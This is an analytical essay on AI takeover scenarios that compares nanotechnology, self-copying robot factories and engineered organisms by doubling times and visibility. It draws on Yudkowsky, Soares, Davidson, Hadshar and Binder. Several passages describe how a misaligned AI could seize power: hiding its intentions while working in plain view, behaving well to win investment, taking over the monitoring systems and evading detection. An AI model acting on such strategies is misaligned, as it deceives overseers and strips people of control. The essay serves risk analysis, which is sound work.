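### From "rapid infrastructure" to a "lower bound"

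In his 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky argued that a fast AI would look for "rapid infrastructure", a way to act on the outside world quickly and on a large scale. He thought molecular nanotechnology would qualify because of its speed and its ready supply of parts. These are the first two premises of the general argument, applied to an AI instead of a company or country.

He imagined that a fast AI might take about a week to get from first predicting how proteins fold to having rapid infrastructure. At a millionfold speed-up, a week is about 19,000 years of thought, and he allowed that the AI might find a better method in that time. The week was only what he could imagine, and he admitted that he was not smart enough to know what the AI would really do.

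AlphaFold has since solved much of the protein-folding problem, and nanotechnology did not follow within a week. This does not refute the chapter's scenario, because the scenario involves a fast general intelligence and AlphaFold is a specialised program.

Yudkowsky drew two conclusions from the scenario. One was that the first AI to pass some threshold of ability might decide the future for everybody, which he called a first-mover effect. The other was that engineers should assume an AI could gain absolute power, because this would expose design faults that a weaker assumption would hide. An AI that would harm people if it had the power to is badly designed, whether or not it ever gets that power. This argument only requires nanotechnology to be possible, but a government estimating how many months it would have to react also needs to know how likely the technology is.

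He kept one opinion from 1999, that AI should come before nanotechnology. A well-designed AI could help people handle nanotechnology safely, but he saw no way nanotechnology would help people design a safe AI. Cheap and enormously powerful computers might even make a dangerous AI easier to build.

Yudkowsky's institute has also argued its case without nanotechnology. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2010), Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues describe a superintelligent AI that uses data networks and autonomous robots instead. They argue that people would be unlikely to survive if it used these to collect all the available energy for its own goals. They wrote that they wanted "rational analyses of AI risks, not storytelling".

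Bostrom's *Superintelligence* brought Yudkowsky's nanotechnology scenario to a much wider audience in 2014. A review on the website Fourmilab retells the book's best-known story, about an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips. The AI copies itself around the world overnight, manipulates financial markets to pay for its work, and then sends out self-replicating machines to take the planet apart for raw materials. In this version, the AI has mostly taken over before the nanotechnology appears, and it uses the machines mainly for mining.

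In 2022 Yudkowsky returned to the subject in *AGI Ruin*, an essay for his institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He claimed that a sufficiently intelligent AI with a modest ability to influence the outside world would easily gain overwhelming capabilities "independent of human infrastructure". In his example scenario, people help the AI at the start without knowing what they are helping to build.

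In *AGI Ruin*, Eliezer Yudkowsky says his usual example of how an AI could take over is nanotechnology, because there has been detailed analysis of what is physically attainable with it. He calls the scenario a lower bound, meaning that an AI could do at least this well and a cleverer one might find something better.

Drexler's calculations in *Nanosystems*, if correct, set a lower bound only on what physics allows. The takeover scenario depends on a lower bound on what an AI could build in a short time, which the book does not provide.

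### What Yudkowsky and Soares said in 2025

Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge in the online material for *If Anyone Builds It* that early superhuman AIs might not be able to build Drexler's machines, even if the machines are physically possible. Their best guess is that a superintelligence could build them, because they think it could solve most of the difficulty by thinking and that testing need not take long.

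They do not doubt, however, that nanotechnology would give its first owner a "permanent and decisive strategic advantage", and they say that an AI with a lead of only months could use it to destroy all its competitors, including humanity. This is a stronger claim than the one Yudkowsky made about countries in 2008. The length of the lead explains part of the difference, but most of it comes from the owner being a superintelligence, which would not have to wait for human designers.

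Yet they write that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical" to the book's argument. In Part II, they deliberately tell a takeover story in which the AI has no general ability to build things atom by atom. They think a superintelligence could win without an overwhelming technological advantage, though they expect it to have one.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect it because they think living things are far from the limits of what is physically possible. One of their examples is an artificial red blood cell that Freitas designed on paper in 1998. It would store oxygen under high pressure in a shell of diamond or a similar crystal, and by his calculation it could deliver 236 times as much oxygen as the same volume of natural cells. They do not insist that this design would work, but argue that an engineer needs only one successful design, even if a thousand others fail.

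This is a good argument that some very powerful technology remains to be discovered, but not that an AI would discover it soon. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that skeptics are often right that a new technology is further off than enthusiasts believe. Timing matters a great deal in a takeover scenario, because an AI that needs thirty years to build its machines is in a very different position from one that needs a month.

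### What changes without nanotechnology

If nanotechnology is impossible, or if even a superintelligence would need decades to develop it, an AI might still want to take over and might still succeed, but four features of the scenario would change.

| | With fast nanotechnology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Possibly days or weeks after the first working machine | Limited by how fast ordinary factories, robots or political power can grow |
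| Warning time | Possibly none | Probably longer, since large changes would be visible |
| Secrecy | The AI hides a small project for a short time | The AI hides its intentions while working in plain view |
| Need for people | Ends when the machines can supply power and computers | Lasts until ordinary machines can do the same |

A longer takeover gives people more chances to notice. If they had a 5% chance each month of discovering what the AI was planning, the chance that it could keep its secret for n months would be

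0.95ⁿ

If an AI preparing a takeover had a 5% chance of being discovered each month, its chance of going undetected would be 95% for one month, 54% for a year and about 5% for five years. The 5% monthly risk is an invented figure, and the real risk would not stay constant. It might fall as people came to trust the AI and let it run the monitoring systems. People might also see everything the AI built and suspect nothing, because they had asked for the factories.

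In one online argument, a person who thought AI could take over without nanotechnology cited Stalin, who gained control of the Soviet Union with merely human intelligence. A sceptic replied that Stalin took years and already held a high position in the ruling party. He also had other people to run the railways and grow the food. The example supports both sides, since it shows that someone can gain power over people without any new technology but still needs them afterwards.

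An AI could therefore take control first and develop nanotechnology later. People would keep the power stations running under its orders while it worked on machines to replace these workers. Slow progress in nanotechnology would then not prevent the takeover, but the AI would have to keep people alive and working for longer, and they might still resist during that time.

The speed of a takeover also affects which precautions are worth taking. If a takeover would take only weeks, laws have to be in place before it starts, but legislators are reluctant to act against something that has never happened and sounds like science fiction. If it would take years, governments could respond to early signs, and monitoring the AIs inside large data centres would be more useful, because an escaped copy could do little without human help.

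International agreements would also depend on how fast industry can grow. Suppose countries with nine tenths of the world's industry agree to stop, and an AI in the remaining tenth keeps growing. It needs just over three doublings to match them, which takes about three weeks if its industry doubles every week and about three years if it doubles every year.

### Does the example do more harm than good?

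In a 2013 post titled *For FAI*, a writer with some experience in materials science asked whether people worried about AI should stop talking about nanotechnology. The writer accepted that a superhuman AI could take control of the Earth by ordinary means, such as manipulating people, rigging elections and killing its enemies. But talk of machines that may be physically impossible set off the writer's "crackpot alarm" and made the literature embarrassing to show to colleagues.

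The post also points out that an AI takeover using nanotechnology can't be more likely than an AI takeover of any kind, though the added detail can make the story feel more plausible. The writer considered molecular nanotechnology less likely than superhuman AI, so combining the two could only weaken the case.

Some of those who replied said that nanotechnology was never meant as a necessary step. One reader had always taken Yudkowsky to mean that the AI would invent some powerful technology or use an existing one in a new way. With a dozen possibilities, the chance that at least one works could be high. For example, if ten technologies each had an independent 20% chance, the chance of at least one success would be

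1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%

But the chances may not be independent. If all ten require years of laboratory work, that delay could make them all too late, and the combined chance of a quick success might be little better than the chance for one.

The writer's objection to the chemistry was that building such machines from a few bottles of purchased chemicals would be like building with Lego by shaking a large bin of it while blindfolded. Yudkowsky and Soares later used almost the same image for ordinary chemistry, and compared mechanosynthesis to picking up single bricks and placing them by hand. Both comparisons are fair because they apply to different stages. A working molecular arm could place the pieces one by one, but the AI would have to make the first arm using ordinary chemistry.

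Other critics find the scenario implausible because of the research it would require. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, which examines the version in *AGI Ruin*, draws on Moriarty's experience of how hard the laboratory work is. One commenter elsewhere argued that developing the machines would take years of research, which no AI could hide, and that no laboratory was doing the relevant work. The last claim is out of date, since the Ottawa group now places carbon atoms mechanically. But a handful of specialised microscopes would be easier to monitor than a whole industry, so an AI would still find it hard to use them in secret.

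Another critic thought Yudkowsky was wrong to assume that the rest of the world wouldn't respond. The critic argued that governments and companies could prepare defences, because they can read the same scenarios and would have capable AIs of their own before any AI could build a nanofactory. Yudkowsky answered in 2008 that defence is usually harder than attack. Guns came centuries before bulletproof vests, and countries still rely on the threat of retaliation because they have no shield against a nuclear explosion. Preparation would help most if several AIs reached the same level at about the same time and some of them were on humanity's side, and least if one AI suddenly pulled far ahead, which Yudkowsky considered the most likely case.

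Nanotechnology would be dangerous even if it played no part in an AI takeover. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists it among new destructive technologies, separately from the risk that AI overpowers humanity. An AI that followed its instructions could develop nanomachines for a government that asked for them.

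## Could robots or engineered organisms do the same?

A government or an AI that wanted machines to build more machines might not need nanotechnology. Living things already copy themselves, and the world's factories together make all the parts of new factories, though people have to run them. If robots could do those people's work, or if biologists could design organisms that make industrial goods, technology closer to today's might have the same consequences as a nanofactory. The takeover story in Yudkowsky and Soares's book doesn't involve a nanofactory.

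### Robots that build robots

The Forethought researchers Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect AI to transform physical production in three stages, which they describe in *The industrial explosion*, a May 2025 paper they call a rough note. In the first stage, AI directs human workers, who might wear a phone with a camera and microphone so that the AI could watch them and give advice as they worked. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this would make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive, and that the number of manual workers could double once AI had taken over office jobs. Together these changes would raise output about tenfold. The doubling of manual workers is doubtful for the world as a whole, because they already far outnumber office workers.

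In the second stage, robots replace the manual workers. A large set of factories could copy itself, with each making parts for the others' machines, even though no single robot could. Drexler's nanofactory works the same way on a much smaller scale, since none of its arms can copy itself.

The third stage is nanotechnology. Davidson and Hadshar expect engineers to reach it by continuing to shrink the robots, because smaller machines build faster. Davidson accepted in the comments on *The Industrial Explosion* that industry might instead skip the robots and go straight to nanotechnology.

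The world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double. Davidson and Hadshar made two estimates of how fast it could double if AI did all the thinking and the machines got no better. One compares the value of factories' equipment with the value they add each year. US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints both figures in billions, evidently by mistake), so the time it needs to produce its own value is

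5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1 years

They think better management by AI could shorten this by a factor of two to four, and their final estimate is a year or less. The calculation leaves out compounding, which could cut the doubling time from 2.1 years to 17 months (69% as long) even without better management. Slow construction would cancel some of that gain.

The other estimate is based on how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its price. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night under expert direction might do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. At a price of about $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

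Davidson and Hadshar explain why this is too optimistic. The price of a robot today includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the factory will make robots for perhaps ten years. If the number of robots doubled every year, most factories would be new and would have made few robots. Builders would also have to put up factories in weeks, when they now need a year or two. Allowing for both effects gives a doubling time of one to two years. Removing the wages of the engineers and managers whom AI would replace brings it back to about a year.

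They trust this estimate less than the first, and their note gives a doubling time of about a year in the main text but "on the order of a few years" at the end of the appendix.

Growth would speed up if robots became cheaper to make. Manufacturers usually become more efficient as they produce more. For the economy as a whole, Davidson and Hadshar cite about three doublings of production for each halving of cost. Computer chips have needed only 0.2 doublings, while some chemical and energy industries need ten. They expect robots to need between one and five.

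If robots take half as much effort to make, the same factories can double their number in half the time. Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take a year and a half, and so on:

3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years

Mathematically, the number of robots would become infinite after six years, so some limit has to stop the growth first. Davidson and Hadshar expect that limit to be energy. If robots used 5% of the sunlight that reaches Earth, at 100 watts each (about what a human body uses), there could be 10¹⁴ of them, a billion times the number of humanoid robots that companies had ever built. By then the doubling time would be a few days on their cautious assumption about learning, a few hours on their middle one, and less than a second on their boldest.

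The last answer is absurd, which is a good reason not to trust learning curves so far beyond the data. At 50 kilograms each, that many robots would also weigh five trillion tonnes, more than four times the mass of everything humans have made and still use.

### Binder's estimate for the whole supply chain

The value of a factory's output doesn't show whether its suppliers could grow as quickly as the factory. Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) examines this using the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from all the others. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used his tables to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) reports that he was right to within a couple of percentage points.

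Binder supposes that robots and computers do all the work and that the economy reinvests everything it makes. He then looks for the mix of industries that can grow fastest. Von Neumann, who imagined the self-copying machine in a stockroom of parts, also worked out how to calculate this maximum rate. The formula is simple if there is only one industry. Suppose each dollar of output uses up *a* dollars of materials and *d* dollars of replacement equipment, and the industry needs *b* dollars of equipment for every dollar it produces per year. The fastest possible growth rate is then

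g = (1 − a − d) / b

and the doubling time is 0.69 / g. With invented values of 0.5, 0.05 and 0.75 for *a*, *d* and *b*, the industry would grow at a rate of 0.6 per year and double in about 14 months. Binder solves the same problem for 398 industries at once, so none can grow faster than its suppliers allow.

He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000, since its parts resemble those of a car. If it replaced labour worth $30 an hour around the clock, it would pay for itself in six weeks. The cost of computing is less certain, because plausible estimates of how much computing would match a human brain differ by a factor of ten thousand. But the doubling time does not depend heavily on either cost. With factories used as intensively as they are now, making both the robots and the computing ten times as expensive raises it from 1.2 years to 2.1.

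The table converts Binder's growth rates into doubling times. Each row includes everything in the rows above it.

| What the estimate includes | Factories run around the clock, with pauses for maintenance | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 10 months | 6 months |
| Cost of robots and computers | 11 months | 7 months |
| More expensive mining and energy | 12 months | 7 months |
| Delays in building and delivery | 14 months | 9 months |
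| Part of the output goes to consumers | 26 months | 15 months |

Existing industry could not grow this fast at first, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. In the fastest-growing mix, machinery is about 17% of output, compared with 1% today. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates that during this shift, machinery and metal production could double within months, but electricity production would take about four years to double and about two more to double again.

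Binder also considers a simpler case, in which investors divert part of the economy's output to a separate, fully automated sector. Total output would double in about five years if they diverted 13%, and in about twelve if they diverted 0.1%. A sector that started with 1/130 of the investment would therefore be only about seven years behind, provided it could buy the goods it needed while it was small.

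All these figures assume that industry keeps its present methods, which suit human workers and low interest rates. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder removes the offices and driver's cabs that robots would not need, and replaces machines built to last thirty years with cheaper ones that wear out sooner. He also lets industries go back to older methods. If robots were cheap, a 1947 steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery might be a better choice than a modern one with five. By his calculation, the fastest rate at which American industry could copy itself has more than halved since 1947, because firms have replaced workers with expensive equipment. With all these changes, he expects the automated economy to double every four to eight months.

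Several readers thought chip production would hold growth back. Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chips would be a small part of the equipment such an economy needs, and that the industry could make up for slow chip plants by building more. He admitted that he had not looked into this in detail, and that a broader category in his tables might hide a bottleneck. He also agreed that growth could be much slower if AI workers needed a thousand times more computing than he assumed.

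Oil is the only raw material he expects to run short. Building enough factories and equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Readers of *The AI Industrial Explosion* pointed out that companies already turn gas and coal into oil, though only on a small scale. Replacing fossil fuels with solar or nuclear power would raise the doubling time to about a year and a half at the costs expected for 2030, not counting construction delays. With the light, short-lived solar panels Binder designed later in the series, energy would not limit growth.

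The most important assumption is that AI systems and robots that can do every job in production already exist. Binder argued in August 2026 that AI able to do all remote office work could also control robots, and that the hardware is good enough. He also thinks a few tasks that only people could do would limit production less than one might expect. If people still had to do one task in twenty, production could grow twentyfold before it ran out of workers, because the people who did the other nineteen could switch to that one.

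That seems right for tasks that anyone can learn, but some of the remaining work might require rare skills. Running a factory without people also takes a lot of practical knowledge, as a much smaller proposal shows.

### A machine shop in a shed

Carl Feynman, an engineer (not the physicist who gave the 1959 lecture), proposed a self-copying machine in 2024 that needs no molecular parts. It is a 50-kilogram metal shed, one metre on each side, full of robot arms and small machine tools. An AI in a distant data centre controls it. Somebody supplies 60 kilograms of steel castings, electronics and other parts, and the shed builds a copy of itself in about a month.

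He began with an estimate that one machinist would need about a year to make all the tools in an ordinary machine shop. A robot would work four times as many hours but would be clumsy, so he allowed twice as long for each job. He then shrank everything to a fifth of its normal size, which by the scaling law for small machines makes each tool five times as fast:

1 year × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 0.1 years, or about five weeks

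In a comment on the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Carl Feynman described sheds of machines that could build more sheds, doubling in number every five weeks. One shed would become a thousand in a year and a billion in three. His largest single gain came from shrinking the machines, though ovens and electric motors do not shrink as well. The sheds could build slightly larger sheds to make larger products. He suggested putting them on Baffin Island in the Canadian Arctic, where they would build their own windmills and steel mills.

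Steel makes up 92% of what the shed needs by weight, and oil and cutting fluid another 6%. The last 2%, which includes all the electronics, would have to come from outside in a package of about a kilogram. The packages for a billion sheds would weigh about a million tonnes. Like Yudkowsky's machine that lacks one chip, the sheds could multiply only as fast as somebody delivered the packages.

Readers thought the package would have to contain more than Carl Feynman had allowed for. It would need camera sensors, lenses and motor controllers as well as computer chips. The steel used to cut other steel contains uncommon metals, and bearings might be too difficult for the shed to make. Readers also worried that each generation of tools would be less precise than the one before. Carl Feynman answered that toolmakers had solved this by about 1840, with methods for making precise tools from cruder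 ones.

Machining is also harder to automate than it looks. One reader had worked for a company that spent more than a decade trying. Its machines often ran for six hours or more without help, but people still had to deal with whatever went wrong. A robot would have to learn hundreds of jobs that machinists do, such as changing worn cutting edges and pulling out tangles of metal shavings.

A more basic objection resembles Hanson's case against self-sufficiency. Manufacturers use plastics, carbide cutting tools and dozens of special alloys because these save money, so a shed without them would probably be less efficient than the economy it was meant to outgrow. A commenter on the essay *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* similarly argued that machine shops could make more machine shops but mostly work for customers, because the world economy can copy itself from raw materials much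 faster than one shop could alone.

The same commenter guessed that copying a machine shop would take about five years, even if other people supplied the electronics, the special steel and perhaps the bearings. Much of the time would go on repetitive jobs such as making screws. That is five times as long as Carl Feynman's starting figure, but his other adjustments still apply to it:

5 years × 1/5 × 1/4 × 2 = 6 months

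Even on this estimate, the sheds would double as fast as Binder's improved economy, as long as the packages kept arriving. The five-week figure is probably too low, but the supply of parts is a bigger weakness than the proposal's speed.

### What flies and rats can show

Davidson and Hadshar used animals to estimate the fastest rate at which self-copying industry might eventually grow. Bacteria and algae can double in hours but are too simple to build complicated machines, so Davidson and Hadshar looked for fast-breeding animals with brains. In warm conditions, a fruit fly takes a week to grow from egg to adult, and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day. If every egg survives, two flies could therefore become about 200 in eight days, doubling every 1.2 days. Rat populations can double in about six weeks.

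They concluded from this that a doubling time of days or weeks was an upper bound on the speed. A reader objected that evolution had no reason to find the fastest possible doubling time, just as the cheetah's speed doesn't limit how fast cars can go. Davidson agreed that "upper bound" was wrong but thought the error could go in either direction. Engineers might do better than evolution, or flies might be fast only because they do so little. To be useful, the machines would have to make "the robots that make the robots", and eventually everything else in the economy.

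Another weakness of the comparison is that animals feed on energy that other organisms have already collected. A population of flies can double in a day or two because it eats sugar and yeast, and plants took months to collect the energy in that food. A nanofactory that runs on piped acetylene has the same advantage. An industry that had to gather its own energy would grow at a rate closer to that of crops than of flies.

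One commenter on *the industrial explosion* proposed having AI redesign the flies' DNA so that they would multiply as small insects and then merge into large "biorobots", much as a caterpillar's body rearranges itself into a butterfly's. A thousand flies weigh about a gram, and ten billion robots of 100 kilograms each would weigh a billion tonnes, or 10¹⁵ times as much. Growing that much would take about 50 doublings, or 100 days at two days per doubling.

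Davidson doubted that this would work. Metamorphosis rearranges one body, and there is no known case of millions of insects combining into a larger animal. Bigger and more sophisticated animals also take longer to reproduce, which may be unavoidable. Flies cannot follow new instructions because there is no code in which to write a program for a fly's brain. A commenter elsewhere suggested giving each fly a tiny microwave antenna so that an AI could steer it.

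Food would also be a problem. A billion tonnes of flies would contain roughly 300 million tonnes of dry matter, about a tenth of the world's annual grain harvest. Even if the flies wasted nothing, they would have to eat about 150 million tonnes of dry food in the last two days.

Another commenter thought that designing such creatures would require an AI with a superhuman understanding of biology, and that by then nobody would care how fast industry could grow. The proposer replied that very accurate simulations of chemistry and biology might be enough, even for an AI of roughly human ability. Neither had much evidence, since biologists have never designed an animal. AlphaFold gives the proposer's view some support, but a working animal depends on thousands of proteins acting together as it grows.

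Even if the proposal succeeded, it would help less than it seems. The biorobots would still have to build ordinary mines, power stations and factories, because there is no obvious way to make computer chips with living tissue. But workers already account for little of the cost of an automated economy. In Binder's calculation, robots and computers that cost nothing would shorten the doubling time only from 11 months to 10. If the proposal produced ten billion strong workers in 100 days, they would still have to wait for steel and electricity.

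*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* describes a more extreme hybrid, a species whose members build nuclear power plants and chip factories by instinct. Its writer notes that a gram of DNA can store about 215 petabytes, which leaves plenty of room for the plans. It would be harder for the animals to read the plans, find the materials and notice their own mistakes, which takes most of the abilities Binder assumes in his robots.

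### Does it matter which of them comes first?

*If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* mainly argues that sceptics about nanotechnology have less reason to relax than they think. It grants, for the sake of argument, that Drexler's machines are impossible and that nobody can engineer living things. Robot factories that copy themselves would still be possible, it argues, and would be enough for an AI to replace human civilisation. It adds that an AI could make the first few in secret or in an ordinary factory, so that growth would be well under way before people noticed.

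Drexler starts from a more hopeful view but reaches a similar conclusion about the technologies. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies* he writes that "AI is pivotal; physical technologies are secondary", because advances in robotics, production capacity and automated research have "broadly similar implications". He asks readers to treat the article as a heads-up and to set nanotechnology aside for most purposes. But he is writing about what people could achieve with AI's help over the long run. A difference of a few years matters little for that, but it could decide whether one group gets ahead of everyone else.

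A commenter on the essay agreed that any machinery that copies itself without people is a giant risk, but thought an AI's tactics would depend on the kind of machinery. An AI that could make its own computers in a closet would need nobody's permission. If it needed mines, factories and ships, it would have to persuade people to build them, so it would probably behave very well and tell investors and governments how much they stood to gain. People would then find out whether they could trust it only when the factories could run without them. The commenter still thought humanity might get two or three chances to correct a weak superintelligence that had nothing better than robot factories.

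People also disagree about whether robots or nanotechnology would come first. Some expect a superintelligence to find nanotechnology easier than clumsy humanoid robots, and to need little more than one laboratory and a few days. Others suspect that the first superintelligences, limited to the chips available at the time, won't be clever enough to design molecular machines or new animals. On this view, they would first need robots to build more chip plants and data centres, which could take years. Davidson and Hadshar add that some research may have to wait for industry to build the equipment. The slow laboratory work described earlier makes it more plausible that robots would come first, since they could build and run the thousands of microscopes that a nanotechnology programme might need.

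| | Nanotechnology | Robot factories | Engineered organisms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated doubling time | Hours to days on paper, or weeks if it must store and transmit power | About a year at first, 4–8 months with better methods, perhaps weeks later | 1–2 days for fruit flies and six weeks for rats, but unknown for anything that builds industrial goods |
| Inputs | Purified gas and energy in most designs, air and water in the boldest | Ores, energy and a full range of mines and plants | Food, or light, air, water and minerals |
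| Computer chips | Probably, if the machines work as designed | Yes, in chip plants | No known way |
| Visibility | Low at first, high once it needs large solar collectors | High from the start | Low at first, high once it needs farmland or ponds |
| What exists now | Microscopes that place a few carbon atoms | Factories that people run, and robots that fold laundry and assemble boxes | Living things that copy themselves but cannot follow industrial plans |

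The difference in speed is one of degree, although it is very large. Binder points out that with yearly doubling, a two-year lead gives a group four times the production of its rival. A nanofactory that doubled every ten days would give the same advantage after a lead of twenty days. This difference in speed might also shrink. In a January 2026 Forethought podcast, *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher William MacAskill discussed the case for a physical economy that doubles every week.

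Independence from suppliers is also a matter of degree, because all three might eventually do without trade. Binder's automated economy makes everything it uses. The important difference is how small a self-sufficient system can be. A robot economy needs steelworks, chip plants and mines for many different metals, and equipment such as a blast furnace can't be divided into smaller working units. Only a large country or a group of companies could own a complete set. A nanofactory with its own chemical plant might fit in a building, and a bacterium already fits its whole production system into a cell about a thousandth of a millimetre across.

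Nanotechnology and robot factories therefore differ almost in kind in how easily they could be hidden. A nanotechnology group could make a tonne of tiny weapons with few solar collectors, so it would have to build in plain view only if it wanted large-scale production. Robot factories could also make dangerous weapons in secret, as ordinary factories do now, but they could not secretly build the whole industry that supports them.

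Unlike robots and molecular nanotechnology, engineered organisms can't make chips. An AI that depended on them could perhaps grow food, fuel and muscle, but it would still need an ordinary electronics industry to replace its hardware. Engineered organisms would therefore be more useful to it as weapons or cheap labour than as a substitute for the economy.

Of the three technologies, the ones that promise more tend to have less evidence behind them. Organisms have copied themselves for billions of years, and factories have made the parts of other factories for two centuries, with people doing the work that robots would have to learn. No molecular machine has built anything like itself. Someone who rejects every claim in *Nanosystems* can still expect a robot economy that doubles every year or two.

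However, that economy would give people more time to react. An AI that relied on it would have to keep human workers, owners and governments cooperating through the first years of construction, when Binder estimates that even the electricity supply would take about four years to double.
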